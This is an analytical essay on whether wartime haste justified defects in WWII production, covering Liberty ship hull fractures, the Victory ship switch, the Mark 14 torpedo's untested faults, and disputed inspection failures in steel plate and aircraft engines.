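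On Land's schedule, an American programme of Type B ships authorised in December 1940 would have delivered its first vessel around the end of March 1942 and about a dozen by the end of June. The Liberty yards had delivered 153 ships by then. The comparison is not quite fair to Type B, since a government in such trouble would have added slipways for fast ships too, but these would not have produced more of the turbines those ships needed.

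Builders of the faster ship could probably have made similar gains to the Liberty yards by repeating a standard design. The Commission attributed much of its success to a policy of "no changes", which froze the design so that output could rise. In the four yards that each built more than 300 Liberty ships, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that ships 291 to 300 took between 27% and 47% of the labour of the first ten. But if practice had doubled the output of both types, Type A would have kept the same proportional lead, so learning alone does not justify waiting.

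### The change to the Victory ship

By late 1942 steel was starting to limit shipyard output more than slipways or labour, and the Commission asked its designers for a vessel as easy to build as the Liberty but closer in speed to the standard freighters. They produced the Victory ship, which carried about as much cargo as the Liberty and travelled at 15 to 17 knots.

Gibbs had become controller of shipbuilding at the War Production Board, which divided scarce materials among war industries, and he tried to have the programme cut back. Naval Gazing's *Victory Ships* (2022) sets out the dispute. Gibbs argued that yards would deliver more tonnage if they kept building Liberty ships and avoided the disruption of retooling. The Commission answered that when steel was scarce, it made sense to use extra labour to turn it into ships that could carry more cargo in a year with smaller crews. The two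 sides swapped arguments over the standard freighters. Gibbs wanted to cut those as well, and the Commission replied that the yards were already equipped for them and that changing would lose more in the short run than it gained.

Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Gibbs's firm had drawn the Liberty's working plans under a contract that paid it per ship. TIME's *Vickery's Victories* described Vickery as yearning to see the United States become a great maritime power, which required ships that could compete after the war.

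The quarrel itself delayed the new ships. For several months the War Production Board refused to approve the additions the yards needed, until Roosevelt sided with the Commission. The two agencies then fought over turbines. The Commission had planned to avoid them by using the Lentz engine, a more powerful piston engine that was common in Germany, but only one American company held a licence and few people had experience with it. With the Board's help, manufacturers developed a simpler turbine that was less efficient but much easier to make. Engineers also raised the propeller speed from 92 to 100 revolutions a minute, which allowed smaller gears that more of the country's gear-cutting machines could make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff settled the matter in the Commission's favour in August 1943. TIME's *The Administration* reported that Gibbs resigned from the Board after nine months.

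A yard in Oregon laid the first Victory ship's keel on 19 November 1943 and delivered the ship 102 days later, at the end of February 1944. The yard's first Liberty ship had taken 226 days, so the workers' experience carried over. The Commission had planned about 340 Victory ships for 1944, but the yards delivered 209 and fitted out 105 of those as military transports.

Switching to Victory ships disrupted production, though the records do not isolate the effect. The U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1944) shows output falling 17%, from 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 8.6 million in the first half of 1944. The Commission blamed both the switch and the conversion of many vessels for military use. The conversions had a large effect because military vessels have little cargo capacity for their size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that the yards delivered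 slightly more in 1944 than in 1943 when measured by the weight of the ships themselves. But it also found that yards switching to the Victory sometimes laid off workers while they prepared. The first 74 ships of the Victory's main cargo version took an average of 850,000 hours of labour each, while the most experienced yards had been building Liberty ships in under 400,000.

The fall of 1.8 million tons is equivalent to about 166 Liberty ships. The yards finished 104 Victory ships as freighters in 1944, and their extra speed was worth at most about 64 more Liberties. In cargo alone, the change had produced a net gain by the end of 1944 only if it caused less than about two-fifths of the drop. It may have caused less than that, given how many vessels went to the military, and the Navy also gained 105 transports that needed the faster hull. Still, Gibbs had a reasonable case if the aim was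 to move as much cargo as possible before the war ended, because many of the Victory ships came too late to see much action.

The Commission's case was stronger in 1943 than Land's had been in 1940, because delay would do less harm. American yards were building ships faster than the enemy could sink them, so a temporary drop in output no longer threatened the supply of the armies, and turbines were easier to get. With the end of the war in sight, it was also more reasonable to consider which ships would be useful afterwards.

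Land's estimate of a five-year life, which had given Type B its long-run advantage, proved much too low. American owners bought 72 Victory freighters after the war and foreign owners about 100, but Liberty ships far outnumbered them in peacetime trade and were still a mainstay of world shipping more than ten years later.

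## What did the cracks in the Liberty ships cost?

The Liberty ships lost far less service to hull cracks than the three-fifths that would have justified waiting for Land's faster freighter. The decision to build them is harder to defend when the alternative is the same ship built slightly later without the fault, because even modest damage might have justified a short delay.

### How the hulls broke

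In mid-January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke in half at a dock in Portland, Oregon, soon after its sea trials. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) gives the air temperature as 23°F (−5°C). Investigators later calculated that the stress in the deck had been about 10,700 pounds per square inch (U.S. Coast Guard, *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council*, 1944), roughly a third of what ordinary ship steel can bear before it stretches permanently. The *Schenectady* was a T2 tanker, not a Liberty ship as popular accounts sometimes say, but it broke for reasons that also applied to the Liberties.

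Steel usually stretches before it breaks, and the stretching absorbs energy that would otherwise drive a crack forward. Below a temperature that varies from batch to batch, it can snap with hardly any stretching, which is called brittle fracture. A notch, such as a sharp corner, a gap or an existing crack, makes brittle fracture more likely by concentrating stress in a small area where the metal cannot stretch freely. Engineers call steel notch-sensitive if a notch makes it brittle at the temperatures at which it is used.

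Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, tested steel from a smaller wartime tanker that broke in two in December 1948, on a day when the air cooled from 69°F to about 35°F. The crack began in a reinforcing strip along the ship's side. In their tests, this steel became brittle below about 100°F, so it was probably brittle at notches in almost any weather the ship met. It had still met the rules for hull steel, which relied on pulling a smooth bar until it broke. That test could not reveal a weakness that appeared only at a notch.

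The most dangerous notches on a Liberty ship were the square corners of the cargo hatches. A hull bends like a beam as it passes over a wave. When the crest is amidships, the bow and stern droop and the deck stretches. The stress has to pass around the hatch openings, so it is highest at their corners. In January 1944, the deck of the Liberty ship *Samuel Dexter* cracked at the forward corners of two hatches. The crew watched the cracks open and close by an inch for three days, then abandoned the ship because the forecast was bad. The *Valery Chkalov*, a Liberty in Soviet service, had cracked at the forward corners of a hatch a month earlier and broken in two under tow.

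Bad welds created other notches. The tanker *Esso Manhattan* broke in two off New Jersey in the spring of 1943, and investigators traced the crack to a deck weld containing slag and pores. TWI, a British welding research institute, reports that about half of the fractures in T2 tankers began in welds. Tankers had no large cargo hatches, which would help explain why welds caused a larger share of their fractures.

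Welding also let a crack travel further. The Truman Committee compared a riveted hull to a patchwork quilt, because a crack in one plate stops at that plate's edge. The plates of a welded hull form a continuous sheet. The crack in the *Esso Manhattan* crossed the whole deck and ran down both sides. Some witnesses described the noise as a thump, and others as an explosion.

Most ships with these weaknesses never broke, because a serious fracture usually required several conditions at once. By April 1944, 20 welded merchant ships had cracked right across the main deck. Fifteen were in heavy seas at the time, and 16 were in ballast, carrying water or other weight instead of cargo, which in some arrangements bent the hull more severely. Such conditions were more common during the war because ships sailed through colder and rougher waters, and a captain in convoy could not freely slow down or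 change course to reduce the strain on the hull.

### Counting the broken ships

The *Schenectady* and *Esso Manhattan* failures alarmed the Coast Guard's commandant, who suggested an inquiry. On 20 April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy appointed a Board of Investigation with members from the Coast Guard, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping. Two members had reason to defend the programme. Vickery had chosen the Liberty's hull, and David Arnott was chief surveyor of the Bureau, which had told its inspectors in 1942 to put early completion first. Their involvement makes the Board's opinion that the shipbuilding programme would have been impossible without welding less reliable. It casts less doubt on the Board's count of ships that broke, because such failures would have been difficult to hide.

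The Board issued an interim report in June 1944 and signed its final report on 15 July 1946. The government printed the final report as the U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947). Both reports covered large welded merchant ships of every type.

| | To 1 April 1944 | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Ships examined | 2,993 | 4,694 |
| Ships with fractures | 432 | 970 |
| Ships cracked right across the main deck | 20 | 24 |
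| Ships lost | 6 | 8 |
| Deaths | 10 | 26 |

About one ship in five fractured, but fewer than one in 500 was lost. Of the eight lost ships, four broke in two and crews abandoned the other four. Cushing counts 25 complete fractures because he includes a ship that broke across the bottom. All ten deaths in the first column came from the Liberty ship *John P. Gaines*, which broke up off Alaska in November 1943. The men had escaped in a lifeboat that was never seen again. The Truman Committee counted 11 deaths.

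Liberty ships accounted for 510 of the 679 fracture incidents the Board recorded by May 1944. But they were by far the most numerous type, and the Committee thought their fracture rate compared favourably with that of other welded ships.

Later accounts often exaggerate the losses or attribute all of them to Liberties. *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships*, an entry in a Japanese collection of engineering failures, says more than 200 Liberty ships sank or were damaged beyond repair. The Board counted eight such losses among ships of all types. The larger figure may come from the roughly 200 Liberties lost during the war from every cause, mainly enemy action. *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, a summary of an engineering lecture, describes all of the roughly 4,700 ships in the total as Liberties, but American yards built only 2,710 Liberties. *Engineering Disasters*,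 a textbook chapter, mentions nearly 1,500 significant fractures. This is presumably a count of cracks rather than ships, since only 970 ships had any.

The Board's death toll is also incomplete, because ships went on breaking after 1946. In February 1952 the T2 tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke up off New England, killing 13 men according to the Mariners' Museum, half as many as the Board had counted in the whole fleet. A full account of the losses must include these deaths, though a calculation of whether haste was worthwhile in wartime can leave them out.

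### Did faster work make weaker ships?

The Board's figures show how often welded ships cracked, but not whether the push for speed was responsible. Thompson tried to find out by matching Liberty ships to the yards' production records. In the 2001 version of his study, he matched 2,662 ships and found that 362 of them, nearly 14%, had suffered major fractures. These included 103 ships, about one in 26 of those he matched, with class I fractures, which caused the loss of the ship or endangered it.

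Ships that took less labour were more likely to crack. As labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the predicted fracture rate rose from 6% to 20%.

Hours of labour are an imperfect measure of haste, however, because a yard with better equipment can use fewer hours without anyone skimping. At the Calship yard in Los Angeles, the Commission first approved about $9 million for slipways and workshops, and eventually authorised about three times that. The later money paid for heavier cranes and more automatic welding equipment. The yard's first ship took 1.73 million hours and its quickest took 406,000. Much of that saving must have come from the equipment and from finishing the yard, which workers were still building when they laid the first keels.

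But speed could plausibly have weakened the ships. Thompson blames poor supervision and incentive pay for fast work, which encouraged defective welding. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour, so faster welders could save a yard a lot of time. A welder paid by the foot loses money by cleaning slag out of a joint or filling it to its full depth, and an inspector who sees only the surface may not notice when the welder skips these steps. In the extreme case, called slugging, welders hid loose metal under a thin weld. This left a gap inside the joint, the kind of notch that starts a crack.

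Few people were available to catch such work. In June 1944 the Board still considered the number of competent supervisors, inspectors and workers "quite inadequate", because the industry's growth, high turnover and the military draft had largely cancelled out the training programmes. It also found that early in the war yards had generally disregarded planned welding procedures wherever these seemed to slow production, even though suitable plans were available.

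Thompson also adjusted the yards' productivity for the lower quality of their ships. He measured growth of 122% before the adjustment and 113% after it, so the decline in quality cancelled only about 7% of the gain. This is good evidence that most of the gain was real despite the cracks, but it doesn't show how much time the yards saved by taking shortcuts instead of welding carefully.

Thompson's explanation probably overstates the role of bad welding in the Liberties' cracks. The *Samuel Dexter* and the *Valery Chkalov* cracked at hatch corners, where even an excellent weld would have been under high stress. In its final report, the Board blamed notches in general, together with notch-sensitive steel. Some tests were falsified, but nearly all of that steel met the specification, and the Board did not find that the substandard plates had contributed to the fractures.

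### The break-even delay

If each of the 362 ships with major fractures lost three months of service, the total loss was about 1,090 ship-months. Delaying all of the roughly 2,700 Liberty ships by 12 days would have lost about the same amount. On this assumption, waiting for a ship that never cracked would have been worthwhile only if the wait was shorter than 12 days.

That figure leaves out several costs:

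- Some ships fractured more than once. By April 1944, the Board had recorded 577 occasions on 432 ships, or 1.34 per ship.
- A lost ship was out of service for the rest of the war. The table below assumes that all eight lost ships were Liberties, which overstates the loss, and that each would have served for another 20 months.
- Repairs used labour that could have built new ships. The table assumes 50,000 hours for each fracture. At 500,000 hours a ship, the repairs would have used the labour of about 48 new Liberties, and each of these might have served for a year.
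- Yards had to modify ships that had not cracked. The table allows a week out of service for each of 2,000 ships.

The allowances for repairs and modifications are guesses, chosen to be fairly generous to the case for waiting.

| Costs included | Ship-months lost | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three months for each fractured ship | 1,090 | 12 days |
| Repeat fractures as well | 1,450 | 16 days |
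| Lost ships as well | 1,610 | 18 days |
| Repair labour as well | 2,190 | 25 days |
| Modifications to other ships as well | 2,650 | 30 days |

Even with all of these losses included, the break-even delay is only about a month, and it may have been shorter. If the improved ships had still cracked at a rate of 5%, the excess loss from failures in the first row would fall to about 690 ship-months, or eight days of delay. Three months may also be too long an estimate for most fractures. If only the 103 class I cases took that long and the others took two weeks each, the first row would fall to five days.

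Land added that riveted ships leaked and needed their rivets redriven whenever they went into dock, problems that welded ships mostly avoided. He also maintained that welded ships survived bombs, mines and torpedoes better. Land was defending his own programme, but his point about rivets is sound. A comparison with riveted Liberty ships would have to subtract their repair time from the losses in the table.

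Counting every ship-month equally also makes waiting look better than it would have been. Delaying the whole programme would have taken ships away in 1942, when losses were worst. The fractures mostly came later. The Board first counted more than half of the 970 cracked ships after April 1944, when shipping was much less scarce.

The calculation covers only cargo, not deaths. Fractures killed 26 people across all types of welded ship in the period the Board covered. Having fewer ships in 1942 would probably have caused deaths too, by prolonging the war or leaving armies short of supplies, but nobody can say how many.

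The yards would have had to wait years for steel that would not turn brittle. According to the letter that accompanied Williams and Meyerson's report, nobody had recognised notch sensitivity as an important property when the Commission bought the steel for that ship. In June 1944, the Board still had 11 research projects under way, including studies of steel's behaviour in the cold and the stresses left by welding. Two years later, it concluded that the specifications still could not exclude notch-sensitive steel. The United States could not have waited that long for cargo ships, so the case for building with the steel it had is very strong.

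Going back to riveting would have been quicker than waiting for new steel, but probably still too slow. The new yards were equipped for welding and had few of the compressors, hoses and pneumatic tools that riveters needed. If equipping the yards for riveting, finding the workers and building more slowly had delayed the average ship by even a month, the delay would have done more harm than the cracks did.

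### The cracks that no one had to accept

Much of the damage could have been avoided without delaying the ships. In the spring of 1943 the Commission changed the design, and the fracture rate fell from about 30% to 5% in four months. Deliveries still rose that spring, and building times had fallen further by September.

Newer ships had spent less time at sea, so their fracture rate should have been somewhat lower even if they were no stronger. But ships built four months apart in 1943 went through the same two winters afterward, and a few months of extra service can hardly explain a sixfold difference. Better workmanship, which also required no delay, may explain part of it. The Board noticed that yards had followed their welding plans more closely since January 1943, after people saw what careless work could do.

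The change also helps make sense of Thompson's results. Labour per ship was still falling in 1943, which on its own should have raised the fracture rate. A better design could more than offset this, so the yards did not have to sacrifice as much soundness for speed as his 6% and 20% might suggest.

By a rough calculation, an earlier change might have saved about 600 ship-months, more than half of the basic loss. The yards had delivered 807 Liberty ships by the end of March 1943. If 30% of those ships cracked, and 5% of the ones that followed, the total would be about 335, fairly close to the 362 that Thompson found. At a 5% rate from the beginning, about 200 fewer ships would have cracked, saving three months each.

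Modifying ships already in service was slower, because yards could do the work only when the armed forces could spare the ship. The Board ordered four riveted seams, known as crack arrestors, along the deck of each Liberty. Yards cut a slot in the deck and covered it with a riveted strap, so that a crack running across the ship would stop at the slot. The U.S. Coast Guard (1946) still had to insist on the work after several more fractures. From 1 April 1946, it refused inspection certificates to Liberties carrying more than 12 passengers unless they had the straps and reinforced hatch corners. Crack arrestors could limit a fracture but not prevent one from starting, and both of the tankers that broke up in 1952 had them.

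### Could anyone have known sooner?

Shipbuilders knew before the war that cracks tended to start at openings and sharp corners. The Truman Committee listed several passenger ships that had cracked in this way, including the large liners *Leviathan* and *Majestic*, whose damage naval architects had described in detail in 1930. The Board acknowledged that avoiding square corners was already good practice in riveted ships. The 1938 collapse of a welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium was also a warning about welding. TWI concludes from both the bridge and the wartime ships that joint design and weld quality matter.

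Other evidence was reassuring. The US Navy had steadily extended its use of welding since the early 1920s without a disastrous failure, and small welded merchant vessels had done well. The classification societies and government inspectors judged this experience sufficient to justify large welded ships, but it was a weak guide to how ships of that size would perform. Until about 1936, shipbuilders had welded almost no merchant vessels except small ships and barges, and the Navy still used rivets at carefully chosen joints in its largest warships.

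There was little evidence from the Liberties at first, because the yards had delivered only 33 by the end of March 1942. The winter of 1942–43 was the first with large numbers at sea, so a change in the spring of 1943 was a fairly quick response to what happened in service. But welded hulls had also been cracking on the slipways, which riveted hulls did not do. Someone who collected the yards' reports of these cracks could have had evidence of the problem before that winter.

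Taking ten ships out of service for a month of testing would have lost ten ship-months, while an earlier change of design might have saved 600. The hard part was choosing the right test. After the fractures began, the Board bent five complete ships and measured the strain in their plates. The results agreed with the designers' calculations, so the same trial in 1941 would probably have convinced everyone that the hulls were safe. The useful test was to break notched plates in the cold, but few shipbuilders then had any reason to think of it. Even in 1944, the Board was seriously considering the stresses left by shrinking welds, which it later decided had contributed little to the fractures.

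Blaming officials for failing to order better steel in 1941 is therefore unreasonable. But improving the hatch corners did not require understanding why the steel was brittle. Gibbs's firm was redrawing the British plans that winter anyway, and it could have reinforced or rounded the corners before the yards cut their first plates. Designers already knew that cracks started there, and they were about to remove most of the riveted seams that had stopped the cracks from spreading.

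## Which wartime defects saved no time?

Designers could have strengthened the Liberty ships' square hatch corners without delaying deliveries, so the need for speed does not justify the damage those corners caused. The same is true of any wartime defect that engineers could have removed without delay, because accepting it gained nothing that would justify even modest harm.

The Mark 14 torpedo, the main weapon of American submarines in the Pacific, is the clearest example of a defect that saved no time. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, dates the start of its development to 1922. It still had three serious faults when it entered combat in December 1941, and the Navy took another 21 months to fix them.

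### How each fault hid the next

The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its crew set it. Its depth gear measured water pressure through a port near the tail, but water rushing past the hull lowered the pressure there, so the gear registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. According to a history from the Naval Submarine League, the Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, missed this because its engineers checked depth with a recorder that also measured pressure. The flow lowered the pressure at the recorder by almost the same amount, so the two instruments gave similar readings. Both would have read correctly in a stationary torpedo in a tank. Combat warheads were also heavier than the heads Newport used for calibration, which added to the error.

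The magnetic exploder was supposed to fire the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where the hull had little protection. It responded to the changes a steel hull causes in the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field. The size and position of those changes depend on how steeply the field dips into the earth. The angle is about 60 degrees at Newport but shrinks towards zero near the magnetic equator. In the Pacific, the device often fired early or not at all.

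The backup was a contact exploder whose firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. On a square hit, the shock could bend the pin's guides or jam the pin against them. The mechanism had worked in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46, which nearly doubled the forces on impact. Square hits were more likely to fail than glancing ones, which were gentler.

These faults came to light one at a time. While torpedoes ran too deep, many passed under their targets, and a captain could not tell a failed exploder from a miss. After crews corrected the depth, they saw far more early explosions and duds. After the Navy switched off the magnetic exploder, torpedoes had to strike the hull to explode, and the contact exploder's weakness became obvious.

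### Two live shots in fifteen years

On 26 May 1926 the Navy fired two torpedoes with early magnetic exploders at the hulk of the old submarine *L-8*. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, one blew the hulk in two and the other passed underneath without exploding. The Navy never tried the exploder on a live warhead again before the war. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, adds that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target in peacetime.

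The Navy's exercises could hardly have revealed the torpedo's faults. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* describes how crews filled the test head with water instead of explosive so that they could recover the torpedo, and set it to run deep so that it would not damage the target ship. A camera pointing upwards replaced the magnetic sensor, as Cox explains, and the Navy counted a run as a success if the torpedo went under the ship. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep would have met that standard.

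Thrift was one reason the Navy avoided tests that could destroy a torpedo. Each cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and few officers wanted to answer for losing one. But the Navy could have checked how deep its torpedoes ran more cheaply by firing them through a fishing net, since a torpedo can pass through one and still float afterwards. Rear Admiral William Blandy, who headed the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department, had no motive to exaggerate his own organisation's negligence. Yet he told Newport in 1943 that even peacetime funds would have paid for much of the work it was then doing.

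Secrecy and isolation probably did as much harm. Newport had a monopoly on designing and making torpedoes from 1923, so no rival engineers examined its work, and security rules kept even some submariners from fully understanding how the magnetic exploder worked. Secret work did not have to be this isolated. The Naval Submarine League contrasts Newport with the Naval Research Laboratory, which was working on radar at about the same time. The laboratory disclosed everything to the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937 and brought in another company the next year.

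None of these reasons involves a shortage of time. Japan tested its torpedoes extensively with live warheads against target ships. It developed its large oxygen-driven torpedo, the Type 93, from the early 1920s until 1935, with several accidental explosions during that time. By 1935 the Mark 14 had been in development for about as long, and the United States had six more years of peace to test it.

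### What the trials found

Newport's tests in October 1941, before Pearl Harbor, suggested that the Mark 14 torpedo ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands at the time. The Bureau of Ordnance wrote to the Pacific submarine commander about the error on 30 March 1942 and to submarine forces generally on 29 April.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in western Australia, then had his crews measure the depth themselves. On 20 and 21 June the *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through a fishing net across Frenchman's Bay at Albany. They ran an average of 11 feet too deep, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The Council of American Ambassadors records that one set for ten feet cut the net at 25. The Bureau rejected the results and advised Lockwood to save his torpedoes. On 18 July the *Saury* fired five more, and all of them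 ran deep. In August, after the head of the Navy intervened, the Bureau agreed that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep. Crews had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat before these eight test shots settled the question.

The magnetic exploder stayed in use longer. On 9 April 1943 the *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox estimates that seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier. By then Lockwood commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines and had received decoded Japanese messages that reported premature explosions. On 24 June the fleet ordered its crews to disable the device, though submarines in the south-west Pacific kept using it until December. The captain of the *Sargo* had disabled it on his own initiative in December 1941 and got into trouble for it.

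A month after the fleet's order, the *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and kept firing at the stationary ship. It fired 15 torpedoes in all and its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded. The captain brought one torpedo home, and examiners found nothing wrong with it. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates from 90 feet, while the Bureau fired at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. Both sets of trials showed that a square impact could stop the firing pin. A lighter pin and a stronger spring solved the problem within weeks.

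The Bureau had some reason to be sceptical, because combat reports were confusing. Some captains claimed hits with over 60% of their shots, while others using the same equipment in the same waters managed under 10%. One report in mid-1943 listed nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, whereas the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity repeats an estimate that between 50% and 80% of Mark 14s failed. Neither figure deserves much trust, because a captain firing at night from periscope depth could seldom see why a torpedo had not worked. That uncertainty was a good reason to run a controlled trial early.

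### What the missing tests would have cost

A generous test programme might have destroyed 50 torpedoes, at a cost of about $500,000. The figure of 50 is a guess, but it is more than six times the number fired through the net at Albany. Military History Online's *Fizzling Fish and Hidebound Bureucrats* puts submarine torpedo production at 60 a month in early 1942, so 50 would have been less than a month's output.

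American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that they claimed 211 ships sunk, but a check of Japanese records after the war reduced the total to 109, or about 13 torpedoes for each ship. If the faults prevented a fifth of the sinkings that sound torpedoes would have achieved, sound torpedoes would have sunk 27 more ships that year, or 109 more if the faults prevented half. A fifth of the torpedoes fired were worth $2.9 million, nearly six times the cost of the tests.

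The dollar cost of testing understates the sacrifice, because submarines were going to sea short of torpedoes. If the Navy had taken all 50 test torpedoes from its 1942 supply, it would have given up about four sinkings at that year's rate. The tests would still have made up for that loss if they had made the remaining torpedoes just 4% more effective. Testing in the 1930s, when there were no enemy ships to sink, would have required an even smaller sacrifice.

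Some of the 1,442 torpedoes were older Mark 10s, which ran only about four feet too deep, and reliable torpedoes would not have cured bad aim or excessive caution. The magnetic exploder also sank some ships, perhaps many. These points reduce the estimated loss, but the tests would still have been worthwhile unless the loss was tiny. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* calls the first two years of war the Mark 14's real test period. Some captains lost their commands during that period after their torpedoes failed.

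The same neglect of testing put aircrews in more danger. American pilots had to drop the Mark 13 aerial torpedo from low altitude and at low speed, because the Navy believed this protected the torpedo. At Midway in June 1942, the Japanese shot down nearly all the torpedo bombers, and none scored a hit. Tests after the battle showed that slow, low drops damaged the torpedo more, because it entered the water at a flat angle. The bombers would have been vulnerable to fighters anyway, but at least part of their exposure had no benefit.

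### Steel plate and an acquittal

The other two cases, both of which the Truman Committee investigated, are less clear. The Carnegie-Illinois employees who reported false strength records in March 1943 said that the company, a subsidiary of US Steel, had also faked chemical analyses. The plate was for the Navy, the Maritime Commission and America's allies. The company's president, J. Lester Perry, denied that senior management was involved. His only explanation, according to *U.S. Steel Tests*, was that a few men who believed the plates were good enough had grown lax under the pressure of heavy production.

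That May a federal grand jury indicted the company. The press report *Steel Company Charged* says the indictment accused it of destroying test records on the night of 17 March, less than a week before the employees' statements became public. A year later a jury acquitted the company of falsely certifying plate, and the judge directed an acquittal on the charge of destroying records because the government could not connect the company with their destruction. This account of the acquittals comes from Carnegie-Illinois Steel's own triumphant statement, in which Perry also said that no witness had testified to the delivery of any defective plate.

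The acquittal means that the government did not prove the company's guilt, but it does not show that every test report was accurate. Perry still conceded that there might have been irregularities, though only over minor departures from the specification. Investigators of the ship fractures did not trace any of them to substandard plate. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* therefore overstates the evidence when it lists the sale of faulty steel as an established finding.

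Suppose the employees were right that the mill faked test reports. If the plates were sound, they would have passed an honest test, so faking the result saved only the trouble of testing. If they were too weak, faking let the mill ship steel it would otherwise have had to replace, but it could have shipped the same steel by asking its customers to accept a lower strength. The American Bureau of Shipping had already shown that it would relax its standards to get ships sooner. An open request would also have let the yards use the weaker plate where strength mattered least. With false reports, they couldn't tell which plate was weak.

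### Engines at Lockland

The Wright engine plant at Lockland is the hardest of the three cases, because tighter inspection there did reduce output. The Army had given the plant an "A" rating, which left most of the inspection to the company while the Army made spot checks. According to the Air Technical Service Command's case history, the company had a first-rate chief inspector when it won the rating, but he left soon afterwards. When inspectors re-examined spare parts in 1943, they found about 30% outside the tolerances on the drawings.

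The Army withdrew the rating on 22 April and doubled the time each engine had to run on a test stand before delivery. The shorter test runs had at least increased output. In April and May the plant completed 2,310 engines against a target of 3,500, and later in 1943 TIME reported that production had fallen 85% from its March peak. If stricter inspection caused the whole April and May shortfall, lax inspection would have had to ruin about a third of the engines for the armed forces to lose as many, and there is no evidence that it did.

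But the slump is a poor measure of how much good inspection would have slowed production from the beginning, because it also reflects retraining, the re-inspection of old parts and the caution of inspectors who had just seen their superiors investigated. Bad parts also wasted time. According to the Truman Committee's report, as quoted in Time, more than a quarter of the plant's engines failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run, and workers then had to strip and repair them. The slump was also temporary. By the spring of 1944, two of the Committee's senators were saying that output was well up, according to The Cincinnati Post's *Engine Production at Wright 'Way Up'*. The senators had an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but the recovery suggests that the plant could eventually combine proper inspection with high production.

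In April 1944 a court-martial found three Army officers guilty of neglecting their duty to inspect the engines and sentenced them to dismissal, subject to review. It cleared them of conspiracy and of lying to the Committee. The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944) also reported that company technicians testified they had falsified laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders, and that there was evidence that Army inspectors had passed parts they believed defective.

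The evidence that the engines killed people is much weaker. The Levin Center attributes student pilots' deaths to them, and in 1943 Senator Truman promised to look into reports that defective engines had caused 30% of crashes. But according to a summary the Truman Committee (1943) released that October, the Army's accident rate per flying hour was below its 1931–40 average, although the rate of fatal accidents had risen slightly. These figures cover engines from every plant, so they do not rule out deaths caused by Lockland's engines. More direct evidence comes from the Army's later checks, which found engines from the suspect months satisfactory.

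Wright's managers thought the affair absurd. *Lockland Investigation* (sithomas, 2023), a forum post, transcribes a private letter in which Arthur Nutt of Wright traced the affair to an inspector who had rejected a gear over a stray drop of marking acid. The foreman took the gear to the chief Army inspector, who accepted it. Nutt's account is self-serving, but it shows how to save time honestly, because the decision was quick and was made by someone who had the authority and knew what he was accepting.

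### Was hurry to blame anyway?

Perry's remark about men growing lax under pressure suggests a broader defence. A government that demands record output from new factories and inexperienced workers will get some careless work and some cheating. Perhaps these faults were a consequence of haste, even if none of them individually saved any time.

This is partly right. An official deciding how fast to expand engine production should expect more bad parts and include them in the failure rate of the rushed version. Leaving them out because each one was avoidable would make haste look less harmful than it is. But they still aren't worth accepting, because the official can usually get nearly the same speed with fewer bad parts by paying for more inspectors or by checking an inspection rating when the chief inspector leaves. The harm attributable to haste is what remains after such inexpensive precautions.

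Hurry also explains some cases better than others. It explains Lockland best, where an Army general wrote in July 1943 that every rapidly expanding aircraft plant had trouble finding enough trained inspectors. Even there, the Army did not have to leave the "A" rating in place. Hurry explains the steel case less well, because similar accusations had arisen in peacetime. A Truman Committee memorandum, *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*, cites an 1894 congressional inquiry that found one of the firm's predecessors had systematically given government inspectors false reports on armour plate and secretly doctored its test specimens.

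Wartime hurry explains the Mark 14 torpedo's faults least, since its designers had built in all three before the war. At most, hurry delayed the repairs. In 1942 the Bureau was so busy with production and the depth error that it paid too little attention to early reports of duds, and the shortage of torpedoes made every test shot seem wasteful. American thrift cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany's navy went to war with almost the same three faults and was also slow to admit them. Blandy evidently thought there was time for testing even during the war. In 1943, with the fleet still short of reliable torpedoes, he ordered the Navy not to adopt any new torpedo device until the device had passed tests in conditions as close as possible to battle.

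## When did rushing weapons into production pay off?

The Navy gained no time by leaving the Mark 14 torpedo untested, so earlier delivery did not offset its faults. Speed and quality conflicted more seriously in five other wartime decisions. Britain kept making an ageing anti-tank gun and rushed out a new tank, the United States ordered a bomber that had never flown, and Germany took similar risks with an aircraft and a tank.

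### Britain's old gun

In 1940 British tanks and anti-tank units used the 2-pounder, named, like other British guns, for the weight of its shell. It had outclassed the German 37 mm gun when the war began, but by that summer the British knew that Germany was developing a 50 mm weapon. Britain's answer, the 6-pounder, had been ready for trials in the spring. But the country was short of anti-tank guns of any kind. The army had abandoned some 850 of them in France, and in June the factories made only 169 new 2-pounders.

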